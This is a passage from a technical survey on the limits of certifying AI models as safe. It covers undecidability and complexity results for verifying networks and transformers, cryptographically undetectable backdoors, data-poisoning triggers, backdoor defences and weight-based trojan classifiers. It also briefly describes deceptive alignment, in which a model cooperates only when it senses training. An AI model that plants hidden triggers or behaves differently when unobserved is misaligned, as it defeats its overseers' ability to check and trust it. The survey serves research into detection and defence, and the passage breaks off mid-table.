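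The same limit applies to safety checks. For any program M and input w, one can write a new program that simulates M on w in a sandbox and, if the simulation stops, does something forbidden. The new program is unsafe exactly when M stops on w. A checker that could tell whether any given program ever does the forbidden thing would therefore solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues used this construction in 2021 to argue that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligence.

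*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and "opens the safe" if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so no practical test will catch the program opening the safe, but a proof that it is safe would also prove the conjecture.

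Henry Rice showed in 1953 that undecidability extends beyond one forbidden action to every property of the function a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof. Suppose that a program that never answers lacks the property, and that some program q has it. For any program M and input w, we can write a program that simulates M on w and, if the simulation stops, answers as q would. This program has the property exactly when M stops on w, so deciding the property would again solve the halting problem. If the program that never answers has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

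Rice's theorem concerns only a program's behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita notes that an algorithm can decide structural properties, such as whether a program's description has at most 100 states. The norm and rank of ΔW are also structural, so the theorem doesn't rule out the certificates for them.

It also assumes programs with no limit on time or memory, and it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for all of them. Particular programs can still be easy to check. For example, a checker can read a program's code and confirm that it contains no instruction for opening the safe and no way to create one, so the program will never open it. This check is sound, but it is incomplete because it also rejects programs that contain the instruction but never reach it.

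### From programs to neural networks

Rice's theorem does not apply to a language model that computes with fixed precision and has a limited context. Such a model does a bounded amount of arithmetic for each token and stops when the context is full. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts. An auditor could in principle run the model on all of them, so an algorithm can decide any precisely specified question about its outputs.

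Nobody could carry out that computation, but the number of inputs doesn't by itself rule out a proof. Verifiers already prove claims about infinitely many real-valued inputs, because a ReLU network has only finitely many combinations of active and inactive units.

Complexity theory studies how much time or memory a problem needs as its input grows. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. NEXPTIME is similar, but the proofs can be exponentially long. EXPSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

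For neural networks, the basic question is whether any input produces a particular kind of output, such as a forbidden one. The difficulty depends on the type of network and on how long the inputs can be:

| Network | Input length | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward with ReLU | Fixed | Yes, NP-complete |
| Feed-forward with sigmoid or tanh, exact arithmetic | Fixed | Depends on an old problem in logic |
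| Transformer encoder | At most n tokens | Yes, NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how n is written |
| Transformer encoder, fixed precision | Unlimited | Yes, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Transformer with unique hard attention | Unlimited | Yes, EXPSPACE-complete |
| Transformer encoder, unlimited precision | Unlimited | No |
| Softmax transformer with unlimited reasoning steps | Unlimited | No |

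### Why ReLU networks are hard to verify

Katz and colleagues proved the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks in 2017. The question belongs to NP because a counterexample is a short proof that the network is unsafe. It is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The condition "a or b or not c" becomes

1 − ReLU(c − a − b),

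which is 0 if a = b = 0 and c = 1, and 1 for every other combination of zeros and ones. Inputs can also be fractions, so the network subtracts a penalty for each input x:

x − ReLU(2x − 1).

The penalty is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and positive in between. A network that adds up m such conditions and subtracts the penalties can output m only if some assignment of true and false meets every condition. An auditor who could always tell quickly whether the output stays below m could also tell quickly whether any set of such conditions can all be met, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can always do this quickly.

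If NP differs from the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, as most researchers believe, then some safe networks also have no short proof of safety in any proof system. Asking vendors to supply the proof wouldn't help with those networks, even if the vendors had unlimited computing power.

The theorem describes how the hardest cases grow, though, and says little about a typical network. α,β-CROWN still settled most of the competition problems.

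Smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh raise a different difficulty because they use the exponential function. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) shows that an algorithm can decide every verification question about networks with these functions if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and exponentials. Alfred Tarski posed the second problem in the 1950s, and it was still open when the paper was published. The difficulty comes from demanding exact answers in exact arithmetic. If the auditor accepts a small error in the output bound, finding the largest possible output is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks.

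### Transformers and the length of the input

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders, which read a whole text and then accept or reject it, as a spam filter does. It shows that no algorithm can always decide whether a given encoder accepts at least one text if texts can be arbitrarily long and the encoder's precision is unlimited. The same is true if the number of bits of precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

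A limit of n tokens makes the problem decidable. It is NP-complete if n is written in unary, as n tally marks, and NEXPTIME-complete if n is written in binary. The task is the same, but complexity is measured relative to the length of the input, and a million takes a million tally marks but only 20 binary digits. Developers have to build and pay for a context window of a given length, so the unary measure seems more natural for auditing. By that measure, the problem for transformers with a limited context is in the same complexity class as the one for ReLU networks.

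*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves the EXPSPACE result for transformers with unique hard attention. In these networks, each position reads only from the position with the highest score, and a fixed rule breaks ties by picking the leftmost or the rightmost. The paper also proves that deciding whether two such transformers accept exactly the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete. An auditor who wants to know whether an update changed anything faces this problem.

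The proof uses small networks that accept only extremely long texts. In a simple example, the text consists of numbered blocks such as 0000a#0001b#0010c#. At each # sign, the network finds the nearest earlier # sign and checks that the number has gone up by one. With N-digit binary numbers, a network that also checks the first and last number accepts only texts with 2ᴺ blocks, although the network grows slowly with N. When such blocks are arranged in rows, a network can check each step of a computer with about 2ᴺ memory cells. That computer can count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, and the shortest accepted text is at least that long. For N = 10, that text has more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols.

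Nobody could find a trigger of that length by trying inputs, but an attacker couldn't type it either, and no real context window could hold it. The EXPSPACE result therefore does not apply to a model with a limited context.

The EXPSPACE result may not carry over to the softmax attention of real language models either. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) reports that, at finite precision, softmax attention can express only what hard attention can when it breaks ties to the left. The EXPSPACE proof relies on networks that break ties to the right to find the nearest earlier # sign. Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that the problem is in NEXPTIME for the corresponding networks that break ties to the left, so it may be easier for those networks. They leave a similar analysis of softmax transformers to future work.

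### Models with memory and tools

Undecidability returns when there is no limit on how long a model can run. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) covers models that can write any number of intermediate tokens before they answer and can use the distance between tokens. The intermediate tokens serve as memory, and such models can recognise any set of texts that a computer program can recognise. So no algorithm can decide, for every such model, whether it accepts any text at all. Without the distance information, the simplified class of models that the paper analyses cannot even recognise palindromes, so the result depends on the details of the design.

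An agent with tools can get unlimited memory from outside its weights, for example by saving files. Suppose a user tells an obedient agent to run a program and delete the backups when the program finishes. The agent will delete them if and only if the program finishes, so no algorithm can predict the outcome for every program.

Some questions about the agent are still decidable. For example, there is a prompt that leads it to delete the backups, because a user can supply a program that stops at once. But no algorithm can determine, for every prompt, whether the agent will delete them. An auditor could avoid that question by checking that the agent has no permission to delete backups, but this would be checking the deployment, not the weights.

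### What a checker can confirm

Pérez-Acle examines a gatekeeper that reads a program's code and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper must support each verdict with a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle considers three rules:

| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can they cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
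| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The number of steps a program takes before performing the forbidden action certifies the violation, because anyone can run the program for that long. But a program that has complied for a thousand steps may break the rule on the next one. A system that certified every compliant program would also certify every case in which a simulated program never halts, which would solve the halting problem.

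The secrecy rule is harder because the gatekeeper has to compare two runs. If only one has published a number, the other may still publish the same number, and outputs that match so far may differ later. For the third rule, the gatekeeper can't tell what will happen next from a list of requests already answered or from a long wait for an answer.

A time limit makes all three questions decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and see what happens. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this in the worst case. For any checker, there is a short program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker finishes well before step T, the program has time to make the prediction wrong, so a checker that is always right must take roughly T steps on that program. Pérez-Acle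 built such programs for eight checkers and tried limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that ran the program for all T steps was right every time.

For general programs, a static check that is faster than a sandbox on every program must therefore sometimes abstain or make mistakes.

The time-limit theorem is less relevant to a single answer from a language model. Generating one answer takes a known and manageable number of steps, so an auditor who cares about one prompt can just run the model. The auditor's problem is the number of prompts, which the theorem doesn't address. The theorem is more relevant to an agent that works on one task for weeks.

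Real computers have finite memory, so these questions are decidable but impractical to answer. A program that uses m bits has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it runs for 2ᵐ steps without breaking the rule, it has repeated a state and will never break it. But with 100 bits, this check can take about 10³⁰ steps. Pérez-Acle also shows that a checker that is always right about m-bit programs needs more than about m bits of memory, because a program with enough memory to run the checker could do the opposite of what it predicts.

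These contradictions require a deliberately constructed program. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs with 4 to 24 instructions and found that 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30.2% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length tested. Random programs are a poor model of human-written software or trained neural networks, but the results fit Pérez-Acle's conclusion that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones.

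### Does safety survive an update?

Gumbau Mezquita draws a much stronger conclusion, that a system can't be both genuinely general and persistently certifiable as safe. Part of the argument concerns model changes directly. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that turns one program's code into the next program's code. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, then under some further technical conditions no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rule leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

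The theorem is valid, but it doesn't show, as Gumbau Mezquita concludes, that no algorithm can tell whether a system already known to be safe will stay safe after its next update. The paper's own example contradicts that conclusion. In the example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the update makes it answer only the input 0. If the old program is known to be safe, the new one is unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right. The undecidability in the example comes from determining whether the old program was safe.

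For some other update rules, the stronger claim is true. Suppose the new program hangs on input y whenever the old one returns a non-zero number for at least one input up to y. Then the new program answers every input only if the old one always returns zero, and no algorithm can decide whether a program always returns zero, even when the program is known to answer every input. So whether an auditor can predict the effect of an update depends on which updates are possible.

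Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if the system can use only a small, fixed set of changes. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute safe boxes of weights, which are a restriction of this kind.

Another theorem in the paper states that a system can evade every honest checker with limited resources. The proof constructs systems that behave well on the inputs the checker examines and badly elsewhere. But the paper defines these checkers as using only the system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, so they are black-box testers. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that any checker that finishes in finite time must work this way. Interval bounds are a counterexample because they use the weights to prove a claim about infinitely many inputs in a few arithmetic operations.

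The paper's argument against using AI systems to supervise one another has a similar weakness. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an adequate supervisor must be as powerful as the system it supervises, and would therefore need a supervisor of its own. But a small proof checker can verify a proof about a much larger program. Someone has to find the proof first, but they don't have to be trustworthy.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that finite hardware does not solve the problem. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure, and the paper applies this to all finite hardware configurations. But the paper also states that certifying one fixed finite system is decidable. An auditor with two weight files has a fixed system to examine, so the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

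### General guarantees and restricted designs

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, concludes that no general procedure can certify alignment across open-ended deployment conditions, a more qualified claim than the title suggests. Großmann cites the NP-completeness and EXPSPACE results but notes that they describe the worst case, and that particular systems and properties may be easy to verify. Großmann argues that worst-case analysis is still appropriate because a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult cases.

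A regulator rarely needs a procedure that works for every possible model, though that is a fair standard for the word "guarantee". It needs a procedure that never approves a bad update and approves enough good ones to be useful. None of these theorems rules out such a procedure for a well-defined property.

Großmann's other arguments are harder to answer with a better checker. Human values conflict and change, and AI systems may change them. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" combine a specification, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier. Großmann replies that the guarantee is only as good as the specification and the world model. Systems that are each aligned can also cause harm together. Even if verification were easy, these problems would limit what a certificate about one model's weights could achieve.

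The main reply to the impossibility results is to build systems that are easy to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, agree that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. They propose building models from a finite set of operations that developers have proved to be aligned, and requiring every model to always stop, so that the design would come with a proof of alignment.

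This can work only if combining operations preserves the property, which it may not. Reading a private file and sending an email can each be acceptable alone, but together they can leak a secret. Stopping is also a weak requirement for language models, which already stop when they reach a token limit. The harder task is to find operations that are simple enough to prove things about but can still be combined into a useful model.

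Ordinary software already has safeguards that work despite Rice's theorem. Linux lets users add small programs to the operating system's core through a system called eBPF. A verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that it is safe, which the receiving computer only has to check. The blockchain Ethereum instead charges for each step of a program and stops the program when its budget runs out.

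According to Pérez-Acle, such a gatekeeper needs a list that contains every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. How it treats the remaining safe programs doesn't matter. For example, the only programs it must admit could be those that load a number and return it. An algorithm can recognise all of these from their text, although no algorithm can recognise every safe program.

How many safe programs a sound checker fails to certify depends on the checker and the programs. Pérez-Acle's sound methods certified 98.2% of all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in one simple language for the forbidden-action rule, and were never wrong. A cruder test on simple finite machines, which accepted only those with no forbidden action anywhere, passed 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but 47.3% of those with five. A crude test could therefore become useless for large systems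 unless developers design those systems to pass it, as they do when they train image classifiers to be verifiable.

The wording of a rule can also make it easier to certify. For a rule about visible behaviour, Pérez-Acle proves that certificates can cover every compliant program only if a finite record of each one's behaviour is enough to show that it complies. "Records a signed statement before its first action" meets this condition because nothing the program does later can undo its compliance, but "Never leaks data" does not. A program that signs the statement can still leak data, so a rule that is easier to certify may protect less.

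Gumbau Mezquita points out that restricted designs have drawbacks of their own. A system that must prove each action safe can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. If a system needs a new certificate after every update, it is unavailable while it waits. A wait of some days may be acceptable for a fine-tuned model released every few months, but it would be a serious handicap for a model that learns continuously.

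A sound checker also has to handle networks built by attackers. If the usual conjectures hold, NP-completeness implies that some networks are hard to check, but not that an attacker can produce one on demand with a working backdoor. Cryptographic constructions come closer to showing that an attacker can.

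## Hidden triggers that no inspection of the weights can exclude

Cryptographers can generate problems that only the person who made them can solve. Encryption and digital signatures depend on this. In 2022 a group of cryptographers showed that the maker of a model can use such problems to hide a trigger that even an auditor who reads every weight can't detect.

### Two kinds of undetectability

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of producing a model. An honest trainer runs an agreed training procedure, while a dishonest trainer runs a different one that also produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip the model's answer to any input by changing the input slightly. Both procedures use random numbers, so each can produce many different sets of weights. The auditor receives one model and has to work out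 which procedure produced it.

A test's advantage is the difference between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags honest ones. For example, a test that flags 30% of backdoored models and 28% of honest models has an advantage of two percentage points.

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every polynomial-time test has a negligible advantage. A test runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by every fixed power of that size. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the advantage is small for every test, including tests with unlimited computing power. The largest advantage any test can reach is the total variation distance between the two distributions of models.

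Each definition has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on the test's access to the model. White-box undetectability limits detectors of every design. If a detector's advantage is at most one percentage point at every threshold, its AUC is at most 0.51.

### Which models the theorems cover

The black-box theorem of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). Someone who can only query the original and backdoored models can't find an input on which they differ. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that inspecting the weights reveals this backdoor, because the extra machinery is easy to find. But an auditor who finds it still can't produce an input that sets it off.

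The white-box theorems cover much less. They apply only to networks with one hidden layer of random weights and either cosine or ReLU activations. The cosine result assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, which is also the basis of post-quantum encryption. The ReLU result assumes that nobody can efficiently find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random graph.

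These guarantees hold even if the auditor also receives the training data and the trainer's random numbers. The dishonest trainer can follow the agreed algorithm and tamper only with the random numbers. A proof that the trainer ran the declared program therefore rules out the backdoor only if it also covers where the random numbers came from.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to pretrained image classifiers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends it to networks and language models that makers obfuscate before release, whether or not they have planted a backdoor.

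All these results limit only efficient tests. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a statistical result, which also covers tests with unlimited computing power. Their networks can have many layers but must meet three conditions. The first layer is a fixed matrix of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and it compresses n inputs into a much smaller number of outputs, m. The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

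The second condition excludes ordinary ReLU and any later layer that compresses its input, because both can produce the same output from different inputs. An image classifier usually has to compress its values into a few label scores, so Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of 256 or more numbers.

The key to their backdoor instead turns any input into a different input with almost exactly the same output. If the lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key can find even one such pair of inputs in polynomial time.

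Up to a logarithmic factor, no test for this backdoor has an advantage above √(m/n). An auditor can come close to that limit with a simple test that computes the Frobenius norm of the first layer's weights and flags the model if the norm is slightly low. By the paper's formulas, this test has an advantage of about 0.3 percentage points when the layer compresses a million inputs to 100. For a layer that compresses 784 inputs to 256, as in the clothing demonstration, the advantage would be about 16 points. The theorem is therefore much weaker for networks that compress their input only moderately.

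### The consequence for certificates

Suppose an efficient certifier reads a model's weights and either certifies that the model has no backdoor or declines to. The certifier is itself a test, so if no efficient test has an advantage above ε, then

Pr[certifies an honest model] − Pr[certifies a backdoored model] ≤ ε.

A sound certifier never certifies a backdoored model, so the second probability is zero. This leaves

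Pr[certifies an honest model] ≤ ε.

If ε is 1%, a sound and efficient certifier approves at most 1% of honest models, so on these models it is barely more useful than a program that always prints "unknown". An efficient certifier that approves 90% of honest models must also approve at least 89% of backdoored ones.

Interval bounds and other sound verifiers remain valid for networks from these families, but they will almost never certify them as robust. Robust training of the output layer doesn't help. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that their cosine backdoor works with any method of training that layer, including those designed to give certified robustness.

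The argument applies only to models trained without a hidden trigger by the procedure named in the theorem. It doesn't rule out certificates for a network whose developer trained every layer to be easy to verify, because such a network comes from a different distribution. If a trigger is only computationally undetectable, a certifier with exponential running time might also succeed.

Asking the vendor for a proof doesn't help if the vendor derives it efficiently from the weights, because an auditor could run the vendor's method and the proof checker together as another inspection of the weights. A proof that uses other information could help. For example, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers for training, or that several servers could generate them jointly.

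An auditor who trusts the base model can sometimes rule out hidden backdoors in an update. In the white-box results of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues, the dishonest trainer tampers with a random layer that training then leaves unchanged. If the auditor trusts that layer in the base model and matching hashes show that it is the same after the update, the update did not plant this kind of backdoor.

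The theorem of Choudhary and colleagues is more relevant to updates because their attacker modifies an existing classifier. They compare the backdoored version with the original classifier plus a small amount of random noise that leaves its labels unchanged. They argue that a "sound" detector must accept the noisy version because it is harmless, but accepting every harmless model is completeness, not soundness. A sound certifier may reject every update that looks like random noise, and this would exclude few ordinary fine-tuned models if their updates seldom look like that. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out certificates for ordinary fine-tuned models, though it doesn't show how to produce them.

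### When honest models have the same flaw

Under statistical undetectability, the limit on advantage applies to every yes-or-no question about the weights, even one that nobody could answer in practice. So if every backdoored model lacks some property, at most a fraction ε of honest models can have it.

The honest models of Bogdanov and colleagues must therefore also contain pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs. A simpler problem shows why. If you draw 100 random numbers from a bell curve and put a plus or minus sign in front of each, there are about 10³⁰ ways to choose the signs, and nearly all the resulting sums lie between −40 and 40. With so many sums in such a small range, some will typically be within 10⁻²⁸ of zero. Nobody knows an efficient way to find signs that bring the sum anywhere near that close to zero, but the person who generated the numbers may already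 know such signs.

Bogdanov and colleagues tested this gap on single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted solutions produced outputs of size about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best solutions found by three search algorithms produced outputs of size between 0.03 and 0.13. The statistical theorem doesn't apply to these planted solutions, because an honest random layer of this size is unlikely to contain a solution that good. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests still can't distinguish the planted layers from honest ones.

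Where the theorem does apply, the honest and backdoored models differ mainly in whether somebody holds a key. The two trainers could produce exactly the same file, but only one of them could find the dangerous inputs. Whether anyone holds a key is a fact about people and their records, so no analysis of the weights can settle it. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that a developer could also use the key honestly, by revealing it to prove who trained the model.

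A certifier is right to refuse to certify that no such pairs exist, for honest models as well as backdoored ones. The honest cosine networks aren't robust either. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn noticed that people without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides. Anyone can check such an example by running the model, so the search must also work on honest networks, or people could use it to tell the two kinds apart.

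Kalavasis and colleagues describe a case where an honest model can be harmless and still impossible to certify. Their theorem holds for any training method, as long as the developer then applies indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. Such obfuscation is currently far too inefficient for practical use, so the theorem has little bearing on models that vendors release today.

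### Triggers learned from poisoned data

A backdoor's trigger rule decides which inputs set it off. Many attackers control only some of the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such an attacker can't install a trigger rule that is easy to plant but computationally hard to reconstruct, if the rule can affect training only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

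The proof treats the attack as a learning algorithm. The attacker labels some examples according to the secret rule and trains a model on them. If the attack works, the model misbehaves on new inputs that satisfy the rule and behaves normally on the others, so it has learned to recognise the rule. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises the rule about as well. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

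Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker used two secret rules. Kaneko then repeated the test with three published attacks on ordinary text. Each attacker used 10,000 poisoned trigger examples, and guessing would give an accuracy of 50%:

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
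|---|---|---|
| One secret position holds 512 or more | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret weighted sum of all positions leaves a remainder of 512 or more when divided by 1,024 | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| The text has a certain sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| The text has a certain style | 79% | 80% |
| The text has a certain statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

On the second rule, the models classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. They had memorised examples without learning the rule. Other algorithms might learn it, since it has only 16 positions, so the failure mainly shows a limit of gradient-based training.

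The result doesn't contradict the cryptographic theorems, because the attackers in those theorems choose the random numbers or write to the weights directly. It also doesn't give an auditor a certificate, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't automatically supply them. Tools that search a model for its trigger can sometimes produce such examples. In one experiment, they worked well enough for trigger rules that required up to eight phrases at once, but mostly failed for rules that required ten.

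An auditor who wants to prove that there is no backdoor can't rely on examples of the trigger, because none exist if there is no trigger. The auditor also can't tell from the weights whether an attacker was limited to poisoning.

### Checking each input as it arrives

A defender may be able to catch the trigger when somebody uses it, even if nobody can certify the model in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses an original function from some class and then receives a random input to use as the trigger. The attacker then chooses a backdoored function from the same class, which must give a different answer from the original on the trigger but may differ on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function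 with the trigger, and must say which.

The trigger must be random because otherwise the original and altered functions could swap roles. For example, if a function answers "yes" only on input A and an attacker changes it to answer "yes" only on input B, the new function is as natural as the old one, and no one could tell from the functions which came first.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win by relearning the function. The defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect model, learns a new function from them, and checks whether the two agree on the input in question. The sample is unlikely to include any input whose output the attacker changed, so the new function tends to give the original answer. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

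Christiano and colleagues prove that the chance of winning approaches 100% exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For neural networks, d grows with the number of weights, so in larger models this defence works only against rarer triggers.

The relearning step can take exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, the class also has an efficient defence. Some classes have an efficient defence even though they can't be learned efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of all polynomial-size circuits has no efficient defence, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An efficient defender of these circuits can do little better than guess, even when given the full circuit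 and the triggering input.

Decision trees show how reading a model's structure can be faster than relearning it. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives the answer stored at the leaf it reaches. A leaf 40 questions deep receives about one random input in a trillion. If the original and backdoored trees disagree on the trigger, they also disagree on every other input that reaches the same two leaves. Since they rarely disagree, at least one of those leaves must be very deep. A random input seldom reaches such a leaf in the original tree, so the defender can flag any input that reaches one, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

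Christiano and colleagues want defences of this second kind, which read a model's structure, to work against deceptive alignment. This is the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to stop when those signs are missing. The theorems don't apply directly to that case, because nobody picks a random trigger. Relearning the function could reproduce the deceptive behaviour, because learning would have created it. But Christiano and colleagues have few examples of defences that read a model's structure, and none for neural networks.

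### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The auditor can also try to make any backdoor harmless without judging whether the model has one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Suppose the correct answer is known to be a linear function of one input x between 0 and 100, and a vendor supplies a model that computes 3x but has a backdoor at x = 42. To find the answer at 42 without running the model on that input, the user runs it on two random inputs, say 10 and 70, and gets 30 and 210. The line through these two points gives the correct answer at 42, which is 126. Repeating this with other random inputs and taking the median protects against an occasional bad answer.

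Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that a version of this method works with many inputs. It needs the same number of queries however many inputs there are, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes more examples as the number of inputs grows. But the basic method can magnify small errors. With 1,000 inputs, the model's error on most points has to be 20,000 times smaller than the error the user will tolerate in the final answer. They also give methods for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

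The user doesn't need to trust the vendor to rely on the guarantee. They must check that the model is accurate on average, which takes a modest number of random tests. They must also know how the inputs are distributed and that the correct answers have the right mathematical form, neither of which an attacker can change by altering the model.

Older remedies are less reliable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse a defence that averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input. It protects against triggers that change the input by less than those alterations, but an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can choose a larger trigger. Further training may also fail to remove a backdoor. They prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves all its weights unchanged. They leave open whether their white-box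 backdoors can survive further training.

The method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues does not use the weights. Its guarantee covers the final answers rather than the model, so anyone who queries the model directly is still exposed to the backdoor. The method is also hard to extend to language models, because nobody knows a comparably simple mathematical form for the correct answers to arbitrary prompts.

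## Classifiers trained on the weights of many models

An attacker who only poisons the training data has little control over the traces this leaves in the weights, unlike someone who builds a cryptographic backdoor. No theory predicts what those traces look like, but an auditor can try to learn them from examples.

The auditor trains many models, some on poisoned data, and labels each one clean or poisoned. A program turns each model's weights, or its ΔW, into a list of numbers called features. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from the features, and the auditor chooses a score above which a model counts as poisoned. Finally, the auditor measures the error rates on models not used in the earlier steps. Screening a new model this way is a form of static reading.

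Researchers have used the same idea for other purposes. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) mentions networks that use another network's weights to predict how well that network will do on new data.

### Choosing the features

The simplest features are the weights themselves. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) subtract the base model's weights, rescale each matrix, and keep the 1,000 weights that individually best separate clean from poisoned models. They then fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the model is poisoned.

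An auditor who picks the 1,000 most predictive weights out of millions can easily find a false pattern. Suppose a network has ten million weights, none of which carries any information about poisoning, and the auditor has 50 clean and 50 poisoned models. By luck alone, the best thousand weights would each separate the clean models from the poisoned ones with an AUC above roughly 0.72. The auditor can discover that the pattern is false only by testing it on models that they did not use to select the weights.

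A classifier that uses summary statistics such as norms is less likely to succeed by luck. Huster and colleagues tested whether poisoned image classifiers have larger weights than clean ones, since a poisoned model has to react strongly to a small trigger. The average norms of the two groups overlapped so much that they couldn't be used to tell the groups apart better than chance. But a classifier that received the norm of every matrix separately was right 64% of the time, so the norms did contain information about poisoning, though nobody had a good explanation for why.

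Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues look at the shape of the update as well as its size. Their five statistics for each matrix are:

- the largest singular value of ΔW, which is its spectral norm
- its Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values
- the entropy of those shares, which is highest when they are all equal
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

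For example, an update with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 has the same norm as one with four singular values of 1.73. The largest value makes up 50% of the sum of the singular values in the first update and 25% in the second, and the entropies are 1.24 and 1.39. A backdoor often links a trigger to one fixed response, so the authors expected poisoned updates to look more like the first update.

### The order of the hidden units

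Reordering a layer's hidden units changes the weights but not the function, as the row swap in the small maximum network showed. In general, the matching columns of the next matrix must be reordered too. A layer with 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ equivalent orders, so two networks trained from different random starting weights will almost certainly end up with different ones. The weight in row 3, column 7 then plays a different role in each network, and a classifier that treats it as a single feature learns mostly from noise.

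Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting all the entries of each matrix from smallest to largest. The sorted list is the same for every order of the units, but it no longer shows where each weight was. These are their AUCs with and without sorting:

| Models | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
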